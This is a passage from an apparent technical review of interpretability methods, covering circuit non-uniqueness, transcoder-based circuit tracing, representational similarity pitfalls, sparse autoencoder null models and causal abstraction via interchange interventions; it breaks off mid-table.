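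Changing an answer rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions whose answers the full group changed in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

These alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model favoured the correct answer by a small margin, but for only 4 of the 13 on which the margin was large. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a small effect can change the answer when the margin is small, and many groups of neurons can have an effect that size. Two disjoint subsets that change an answer are therefore weaker evidence of two mechanisms than two circuits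 that each perform the whole task.

In another experiment, 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B passed the usual checks, which seemed to show that they stored knowledge about capitals, but a further test found no sign of this. The model had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other countries, the preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, not information about a particular country.

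Comparing a group of neurons with random neurons is therefore not enough. A second control should insert values from an unrelated question of the same kind. In the two-step questions, this control removed 85–92% of the typical preference for the correct answer, so part of the original effect was general disruption rather than the transfer of "Simba".

### Thousands of defensible analyses of one task

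The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach their decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale asks whether, if a company submitted a circuit as evidence, a second competent analyst would have found the same one.

Mahale extracted circuits for indirect object identification from GPT-2 small. He varied the search method, ablation, corrupted inputs, performance measure, threshold, prompts and random seed, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A typical pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges.

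A fixed set of rules then turned each circuit into a statement like one a company might submit, for example that the model relies on many components in its early layers. Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but statements based on circuits of the same size still differed about the layers 27% of the time.

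Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right and wrong. They agreed on 60% of examples, but some agreement arises by chance. If two circuits are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of examples and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

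Kappa is 0 if the circuits agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always agree. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, from which he concludes that they are not functionally interchangeable.

### One mechanism or several?

This seems to contradict Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different edges performed the same computation. On their reading, two analysts with different circuits may have described the same mechanism in two ways. Mahale's reading implies that the circuits behave differently, so a regulator should care which one the company submits.

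Some of the disagreement comes from the quality of the circuits. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits are about 51% accurate, which is hardly better than guessing between the two names, so two such circuits have no common mechanism to find. By contrast, in the models above 70M, every circuit that Makou and colleagues used retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

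The search methods also differed. Mahale used gradient methods, which rank edges separately and can select edges that do not connect into a working circuit. When Makou and colleagues tried one of these methods on their copying task, the circuits it found recovered 2–15% of the accuracy of the models with more than 160M parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

Poor circuits cannot be the whole explanation, however, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where Mahale's circuits were about 95% accurate. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the models above 70M. But these circuits were 88–96% accurate on average, so unrelated errors alone would produce agreement of roughly 79–92%. The reported agreement therefore doesn't rule out that their circuits also failed on different examples.

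The two findings are therefore compatible. Circuits could share the edges that produce most of the behaviour and differ in the others, which might determine the mistakes they make on difficult examples. The 11 edges common to all of Chen and colleagues' circuits are consistent with this, as is the looser core of Makou and colleagues, but neither study tested whether edges outside the core cause particular mistakes.

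A fair comparison would use circuits of similar size and high accuracy from different search methods, and score them on the same examples with the same ablation. It would also repeat each search with identical settings as a baseline. If circuits from these repeated searches also have unrelated errors, the errors are probably noise from pruning. If repeated searches give the same errors but different methods do not, the choice of method has changed what the circuit computes.

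Ablating several circuits together would test whether the model has independent ways of producing the behaviour. Makou and colleagues say that only this kind of evidence could distinguish real degeneracy in the model from a search that picks different edges of one mechanism. If the behaviour survives the loss of either circuit but not of both, the model has two ways of producing it. The researcher would also have to check whether one circuit becomes more active when the other is ablated, since it might be a backup that normally does little.

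Interchange interventions could show whether two circuits compute the same intermediate results, which comparing their final answers would not reveal. If one circuit identifies the repeated name before choosing the other name, replacing its signal for the repeated name with the signal from a different prompt should change its answer. A circuit with the same mechanism should also respond to the corresponding swap, even if the signal travels along different edges.

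### Tracing circuits in a replacement model

Anthropic takes a less direct approach, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks of a language model. It has millions of units called features, only around a hundred of which are active at each word. Many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or numbers ending in 6. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later layers.

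Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The team built replacement models with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was correct but less than 80% confident, so the match on ordinary text could well be higher.

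To explain a particular answer, the team corrects the replacement model for that prompt by adding error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder and the original MLP blocks, and by copying the original's attention patterns. The error terms guarantee that the corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Similarly, a wiring model that copies its number of edges from a real brain is certain to match the brain on that number. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement and the original may use different mechanisms.

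They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. The full graph can have millions of edges, so they keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

To check a graph, the researchers change features in the original model and see whether the other features and the answer change as predicted. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, because the size stayed about right while the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

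The team describes such results as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. These interventions are much better evidence than the matching output because they test the original model. But the team held attention patterns fixed, so the interventions could not reveal effects that come from changes in where the model attends. The graphs missed these effects too, and a July 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added a way to break down attention.

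The error terms remain large. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts. The best had a replacement score of 0.617, so about 62% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed only through features. The rest passed through at least one error term, which nobody can interpret. The same transcoder scored 0.902 on completeness, a more lenient measure of how much of the input to each important step comes from features rather than errors. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits that researchers actually interpreted in an earlier study of feature circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

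Even a transcoder with small errors can misrepresent the mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. He trained a transcoder on the network's behaviour, using data that repeated one list of three ones followed by zeros. An accurate account of how the network handles this list needs three features, one for each nonzero number. But transcoders are trained to use few features, so this one learned a single feature that detected the whole list and produced a memorised answer, although the original network had memorised nothing.

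Small changes to the input reveal the difference. A small change to the first number affects only the first output of the real network, but the memorised feature makes all three outputs respond. When Olah penalised such differences during training, the memorised feature disappeared. He considers this approach promising but unfinished, partly because he doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models.

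*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another failure in a toy network whose mechanism is known. The network computed logical functions in several steps, which the transcoder replaced with a sum of one-step computations. The answers matched, but the explanation left out the intermediate steps. This is a serious concern for attribution graphs, which researchers use to find out whether a model reasons in steps. However, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports that transcoders did find interesting structure in a language model, though it also hints that they may divide up a mechanism differently from the original. Researchers can now repeat such checks on larger open models with the free software library *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which its developers have tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

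A replacement may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own MLP neurons and found that these gave as sparse a description as learned features. This avoids the risk that a replacement works differently from the original, but it doesn't make the circuit unique, because Yavuz found interchangeable subsets within groups of MLP neurons.

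## Comparisons of activations without intervention

Researchers who look for circuits change a model and see what happens to its output. Neuroscientists can rarely do this to a human brain, so those who compare brains with artificial networks usually record activity from both and measure how similar the recordings are. Many interpretability researchers also work from recordings alone, for example when they look for concepts in a language model's activations. Such recordings are easy to collect and can cover a whole layer at once, but they can match for reasons that have little to do with mechanism.

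### Two ways to measure similarity

The neurons of two systems rarely correspond one to one, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between activity patterns instead of comparing individual neurons. The researcher shows both systems the same stimuli and calculates how much each system's activity differs between every pair of stimuli. The RSA score is the correlation between the two resulting tables of distances.

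Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that a system that responds to the glossiness of objects and one that responds to their shape can get a high score. Suppose each system has a single neuron, and these are their responses:

| Object | First system (glossiness) | Second system (roundness) |
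|---|---|---|
| Foil balloon | 9 | 10 |
| Light bulb | 8 | 9 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 |
| Branch | 1 | 2 |
| Steel knife | 9 | 2 |
| Tennis ball | 1 | 10 |

If we show only the first four objects, all six distances between them are the same in both systems. For example, the balloon and the bulb are 1 apart, and the bulb and the dog are 6 apart. The RSA score is therefore 1, although the systems respond to different properties. If we replace the bulb and the dog with the knife and the tennis ball, the score falls to −0.5 without any change to either system. Dujmović and colleagues call the false match a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a modulation effect.

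The other common method is linear prediction. The researcher predicts each neuron in one system from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, choosing the weights on some stimuli and testing them on the rest. Linear prediction would also fail to distinguish the two systems on the first four objects, because glossiness there is always roundness minus 1. The result also depends on which system is used to predict the other. A system that registers both properties can predict one that registers only glossiness, but not the other way round.

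### Networks that look at one pixel

Dujmović and colleagues produced the mimic effect in real image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added a single pixel to every photograph, at a location that identified its category, and placed the pixels far apart for categories that were far apart in the first network.

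A second network, trained on the marked photographs, classified them perfectly but did little better than chance when the pixel was missing. It had learned to use only the pixel. On marked photographs, its RSA score with the first network was still about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. When the team placed the pixels without regard to the first network's distances, the score was much lower.

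A repeat of the experiment used recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that helps the animals recognise objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch matched the monkeys' neural activity as well as a network trained on natural images did.

The team chose the pixel positions to produce the match, so these experiments show that a mimic effect can happen but don't measure how often it does. Dujmović and colleagues argue that ordinary images contain similar coincidences because categories are nested. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships and aeroplanes in all three. Two networks that rely on different properties could therefore produce similar distances. Similar inputs can even make random networks look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a correction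 for this that greatly lowers the similarity score between two networks scrambled with random noise.

Networks represent some features more strongly than others, which further complicates comparisons of their activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares networks trained to compute known pairs of features and finds that RSA scores do not simply reflect which features two networks have in common.

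Proponents of RSA have improved its statistics. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents tests whose conclusions generalise to new subjects and new stimuli of the same kind. The tests guard against an unlucky sample, but not against a coincidence that holds across the whole population of stimuli. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), recommends manipulating the images in theoretically motivated ways. The knife and the tennis ball in the example above do this by separating glossiness from roundness.

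*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues on philosophical grounds that RSA cannot establish how the brain actually recognises objects, because different similarity measures match different mechanisms in the brain and the network, and RSA provides no way to tell which of these mechanisms matters for object recognition.

### The same function with different activations

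Two networks can also compute exactly the same function with very different activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when this is possible in a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

output = W₂ × W₁ × input

The weights W₁ turn the input into hidden activations, and the weights W₂ turn these into the output. The weights affect the output only through their product. If we make one hidden neuron's incoming weights ten times as large and its outgoing weights a tenth as large, the output stays the same, but this neuron now dominates the distances between stimuli. More generally, W₁ can mix the hidden neurons in any reversible way as long as W₂ undoes the mixing. To show how much freedom this leaves, the team found weights that solved a task perfectly while the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

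Representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores are unreliable for comparing networks that solve the same task. When Braun and colleagues randomly varied a network's weights among values that solve a task, the scores fluctuated although the output never changed. How well a linear model predicted one network's activity from another's depended mainly on how tightly the solutions constrained the activations, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

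The freedom disappears in some networks, however. Braun and colleagues proved that all solutions to a task that minimize the sum of squared hidden activations and squared outgoing weights have the same similarity matrix, which the training data fully determine. The solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights overall also share a matrix fully determined by the training data, although it can differ from the first.

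A network might end up with such a solution because it has to tolerate noise in its weights. In the example above, an error in an outgoing weight changes the output ten times as much after the change, because it multiplies an activation ten times as large. If the activation and the outgoing weight were both 1 originally, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01, and the expected output error from noise in the weights grows with this sum. Neither tolerance of noisy inputs nor good performance on new data restricts the activations in this way. An RSA score is therefore more informative if there is independent reason to think that both systems tolerate noisy weights, as brains with fluctuating synapses may have to.

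The proofs apply only to linear networks, but Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear one to recognise handwritten digits. They then deliberately altered it so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on the training images. Ordinary training had produced activations that reflected the ten digits, so the result doesn't show that networks usually find strange solutions like this one.

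### How much trained networks vary

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the solutions vary in practice. A recurrent network processes its input step by step, and its state at each step depends on its previous state. Neuroscientists often train one on a task that animals perform, work out how it does the task, and treat the result as a hypothesis about the brain. This is risky if another network trained in the same way would have done the task differently.

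The team trained 3,400 networks on four tasks. The networks had to remember the last signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate waves of a given frequency, or track a position from speed and direction. Training stopped once a network reached a set accuracy, so networks with the same task performed about equally well. The team then compared 50 networks at a time on three levels:

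- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied.
- For dynamics, they approximated how each network's state changes from one step to the next by a linear rule. They then measured how different two networks' rules remained after the best possible rotation or reflection.
- For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent connections after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible.

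| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty favouring sparse or simple weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Feature learning is the extent to which a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks require more feature learning, so the networks' weights move farther from their different starting points and end up farther apart. Yet the networks' dynamics become more alike, probably because fewer ways of doing the task work. Whether two networks share a mechanism can therefore depend on whether we define the mechanism by weights or by dynamics.

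Networks with similar dynamics could also behave differently. Networks with stronger feature learning had more similar dynamics on familiar trials, but their errors varied more on longer trials. The team suspects that overfitting to the training trials is partly responsible.

The effect of size need not conflict with the finding of Méloux and colleagues that wider toy networks have more valid explanations. They counted the explanations of each network, whereas Huang and colleagues compared networks with one another. Large networks could all converge on similar dynamics, and each network could still have many valid explanations. Huang and colleagues also held the strength of feature learning constant as they varied size. Without this control, larger networks tend to rely more on their random starting features, which can make their dynamics less alike.

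Even a set of 50 networks may not include the full range of solutions, because ordinary training favours some over others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find the less favoured ones, by penalising each new network if earlier networks' activity linearly predicts its own. The resulting networks did the same tasks but held information in patterns of activity that changed over time, whereas typical solutions hold it in stable states. Some of the new networks also did better than typical ones under difficult new conditions.

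### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers also try to find individual concepts in a network's activations, often with a sparse autoencoder. According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a model's activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value:

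activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each z is a feature's value and each d is its direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features low. Transcoders work similarly but imitate an MLP block.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore ask a language model to describe each feature from the passages that activate it most. A model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's auto-interpretability score.

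### Readable features in untrained models

If a high score means the autoencoder has found something the model learned, an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time the word appeared.

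They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also more similar between the trained and random versions than between either version and the control.

A random model still receives real text. Most words in that text are rare, and the model gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations. Random weights may largely preserve this structure or even strengthen it, and the team found some evidence for both in toy networks. An autoencoder can then find features that respond to single words, and such features are very easy to describe.

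Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, and on this measure the trained and random models did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while in the random models features in later layers still responded to only one or a few words. The auto-interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a feature for one word can score as well as a feature for an abstract idea.

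Other comparisons have also favoured trained models. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues, whose autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, the random versions of the smallest models scored relatively badly. They conclude that a high average score is not sufficient evidence of learned computation, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing a model has learned.

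### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested so many places that some would pass by chance, and it had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe (a simple model trained to read a property from a network's activations) could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. A harder case is a result that is much better than chance but no better than the same analysis would give on a random network.

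The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would report their uncertainty, and if several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them instead of picking one. They would also compare the result with a null model, for example by repeating the analysis on many networks with random weights:

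p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. As few as 20 random networks can bring p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

The paper applies this test to three probes, using 100 random networks each time. The first probe classified film reviews. It did better than chance at every layer of the trained model BERT, but at no layer was it significantly better than at the same layer in the random networks. The second probe identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and only the middle layers passed the test.

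The third probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random versions kept the trained word embeddings, which represent words before the first layer. These embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than that. The trained layers therefore add some information, but much of what a probe finds in them was already in the embeddings.

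A layer that fails such a test may still contain the information. Failure shows only that the information would have been there even without the training that the null model leaves out. The wiring rule built on random maps served as a similar null model for brain networks.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A null model can also randomise the method instead of the network it studies. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on normal language models but prevented part of each autoencoder from learning freely. In one version, the features' directions stayed random. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points (1 means the same direction,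 0 means perpendicular).

The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B. The concept test measures how well a single feature detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test does involve an intervention, since it changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that others stay the same.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
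|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The average auto-interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for one whose directions were kept near their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. That conclusion is too strong, because they compare the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each test. In their own significance tests, which cover 30 comparisons across several models and layers, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on reconstruction, in 21 on detecting concepts and in 20 on editing facts.

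The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a direction the autoencoder has learned. But when the team raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68. Learning the directions therefore contributes much less to these scores than one would assume from the scores alone.

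Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones the autoencoders found. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all belonging to the most common features, and the fourth found 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9% and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore recover the right features, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not of autoencoders themselves.

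These null models measure how much of a match the data, the architecture or the method would produce on their own. Randomizing the language model's weights shows what an analysis would find without the model's training, and randomizing parts of the autoencoder shows what it would find without learned features. A probe that outperforms its null model shows that training put some information into a layer, but the network may never use that information.

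## Interventions that align a network with a proposed algorithm

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in a layer by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Causal abstraction extends this idea to a whole algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and decide which of the network's activations represent each variable. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the two outputs. If the outputs always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This method tests a claim about what a component represents, whereas the ablations behind most circuit tests show only that the component matters.

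### Moving a carry from one sum to another

The usual method for adding two-digit numbers is to add the ones digits, carry a 1 if the result exceeds 9, and add the carry to the sum of the tens digits. The carry is 1 in 38 + 47 and 0 in 21 + 18. If we run this algorithm on 38 + 47 but use the carry from 21 + 18, it answers 75 instead of 85.

The corresponding interchange intervention copies the activations that supposedly represent the carry in 21 + 18 into the network while it processes 38 + 47. If they represent the carry and nothing else, the network should answer 75. If they contain the whole answer to 21 + 18, it will probably answer 39, and if the network doesn't use them at all, it will still answer 85.

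Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Here are four swaps, with invented results for the network:

| Sum being processed | Sum supplying the carry | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 + 47 | 21 + 18 | 75 | 75 |
| 12 + 35 | 38 + 47 | 57 | 47 |
| 46 + 28 | 38 + 14 | 74 | 74 |
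| 23 + 41 | 21 + 18 | 64 | 64 |

The network matches the algorithm in three of the four cases, so its IIA is 75%. But the carries in each of the last two swaps are equal, so an intervention with no effect would have scored 50%.

The alignment map, the function that matches activations to the algorithm's variables, largely determines whether high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that a network implements the algorithm. Researchers often treat a high score as enough to show this. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, states that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented".

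### Learning the map

The simplest map gives each variable its own neurons, but networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. It has two hidden neurons and answers "true" if its output is positive:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

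h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The proposed algorithm copies each input into a variable and then checks whether both are true. Suppose we align the first variable with h₁. On the inputs 0 and 1, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94, so the output is −1.2, which means false. We replace h₁ with 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1. The matching change to the algorithm makes its answer true, but the network's output rises only to −0.26, which is still false.

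The algorithm is right, but the map is wrong because the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, the output is 0.08 and the answer is true. With this map, the network and the algorithm agree on every swap.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. For each pair of inputs, the program rotates both sets of activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and lets the network finish its computation. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to make the algorithm's answer more probable, keeping the network's weights fixed. After many adjustments, the researcher measures IIA on new pairs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many coordinates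 to use.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network trained to judge whether (w = x) = (y = z). The network aligned, with an IIA of 100%, to an algorithm that first computes the two equalities in brackets. They also got 100% with a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. There, the aligned variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed something the score had not revealed, that the aligned activations stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

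### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any one-to-one function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
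- Each input produces different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information about it.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The team considers these reasonable for language models, although the second and third can fail in some settings.

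With so much flexibility, even a network that has memorised the answer to every two-digit sum and never carries anything can get a perfect score. Each sum produces different activations, so the map can act as a lookup table that identifies the sum, puts the correct carry in one coordinate and puts everything else in the others. If we then replace the carry for 38 + 47 with the one for 21 + 18, the new combination of coordinates doesn't belong to any real sum. The map can therefore turn it into any unused activations, including some that make the network answer 75, which is what the addition algorithm gives with that carry. The network matches the algorithm only because the map does all the carrying.

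Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map on the equality task: single neurons, rotations and a reversible neural network. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest where the network represents the equalities. But IIA was close to perfect in every layer with the reversible-network map. With the most flexible map, IIA was over 80% even on a network with random weights.

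They also tested Pythia models on indirect object identification. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the flexible map scored perfectly on untrained models of every size, down to 31 million. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, which violate its last assumption, so the map must have learned much of the task itself.

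In practice, however, flexible maps don't fit everything. The theorem establishes that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. The score was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. On the equality task, no map scored much above 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input, probably because even the reversible network was too small.

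### What justifies a limit on the map

A natural response is to restrict the map, because success is stronger evidence when the map could have failed. With the map restricted to rotations, the score for the largest Pythia model roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. Restricted maps do sometimes fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit addition, using the version of DAS that also learns the number of coordinates. On new problems, the swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

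A researcher can also fix the map in advance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) based its map on the roles that earlier research had assigned to attention heads in GPT-2 small. IIA was 64.5% for the heads that steer later heads away from a particular name, compared with about 1% for other heads. The score is modest, but it is fairly strong evidence because nobody trained the map to produce it.

Choosing the right restriction is harder. Rotations are appropriate if networks represent variables as directions in activation space, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. Much evidence supports this hypothesis, but researchers have also found features that networks encode in other ways. A rotation could miss such a feature and lead them to reject a correct algorithm, whereas a more flexible map could lead them to accept a wrong one. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation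 dilemma. They lean towards linearity because the results with rotations look more plausible, but admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally. An older debate about how complex a probe should be was never resolved either.

Requiring the map to work on new kinds of input is easier to defend than requiring it to be linear. If a model chooses between two names by their order, it should do so for new names too, however it represents that order. The flexible map's failure on new names is therefore evidence against the map even if the linear representation hypothesis is false.

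Theoretical work by Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, examines how much of a map researchers can leave undetermined. It starts from an alignment in which each variable has its own block of coordinates. Suppose blocks x₁ and x₂ each hold a 0 or a 1, and we replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying x₂ into y₁, so we can no longer set the first variable without knowing the second. The paper proves that a change of coordinates is certain to preserve every alignment built on the blocks only if, apart from rearranging coordinates, it does not mix the blocks. Researchers can therefore leave the coordinates inside each block undetermined. The result assumes that the blocks correspond to the algorithm's variables, so it cannot confirm the algorithm.

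### Dormant pathways

A rotation can also mislead by producing the predicted answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network that returns its input x unchanged. It has three hidden neurons, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

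Suppose the input is 1 and we insert activations from the input 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes it to 5. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so a swap along this direction adds 2 to each. The hidden values become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap changes the output by carrying information from the disconnected neuron, h₁, into the dormant one, h₂.

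They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names, first in an MLP block and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. In the table, a 100% shift would remove the model's average preference for the correct name.

| Activations replaced | Shift in preference | Answers changed |
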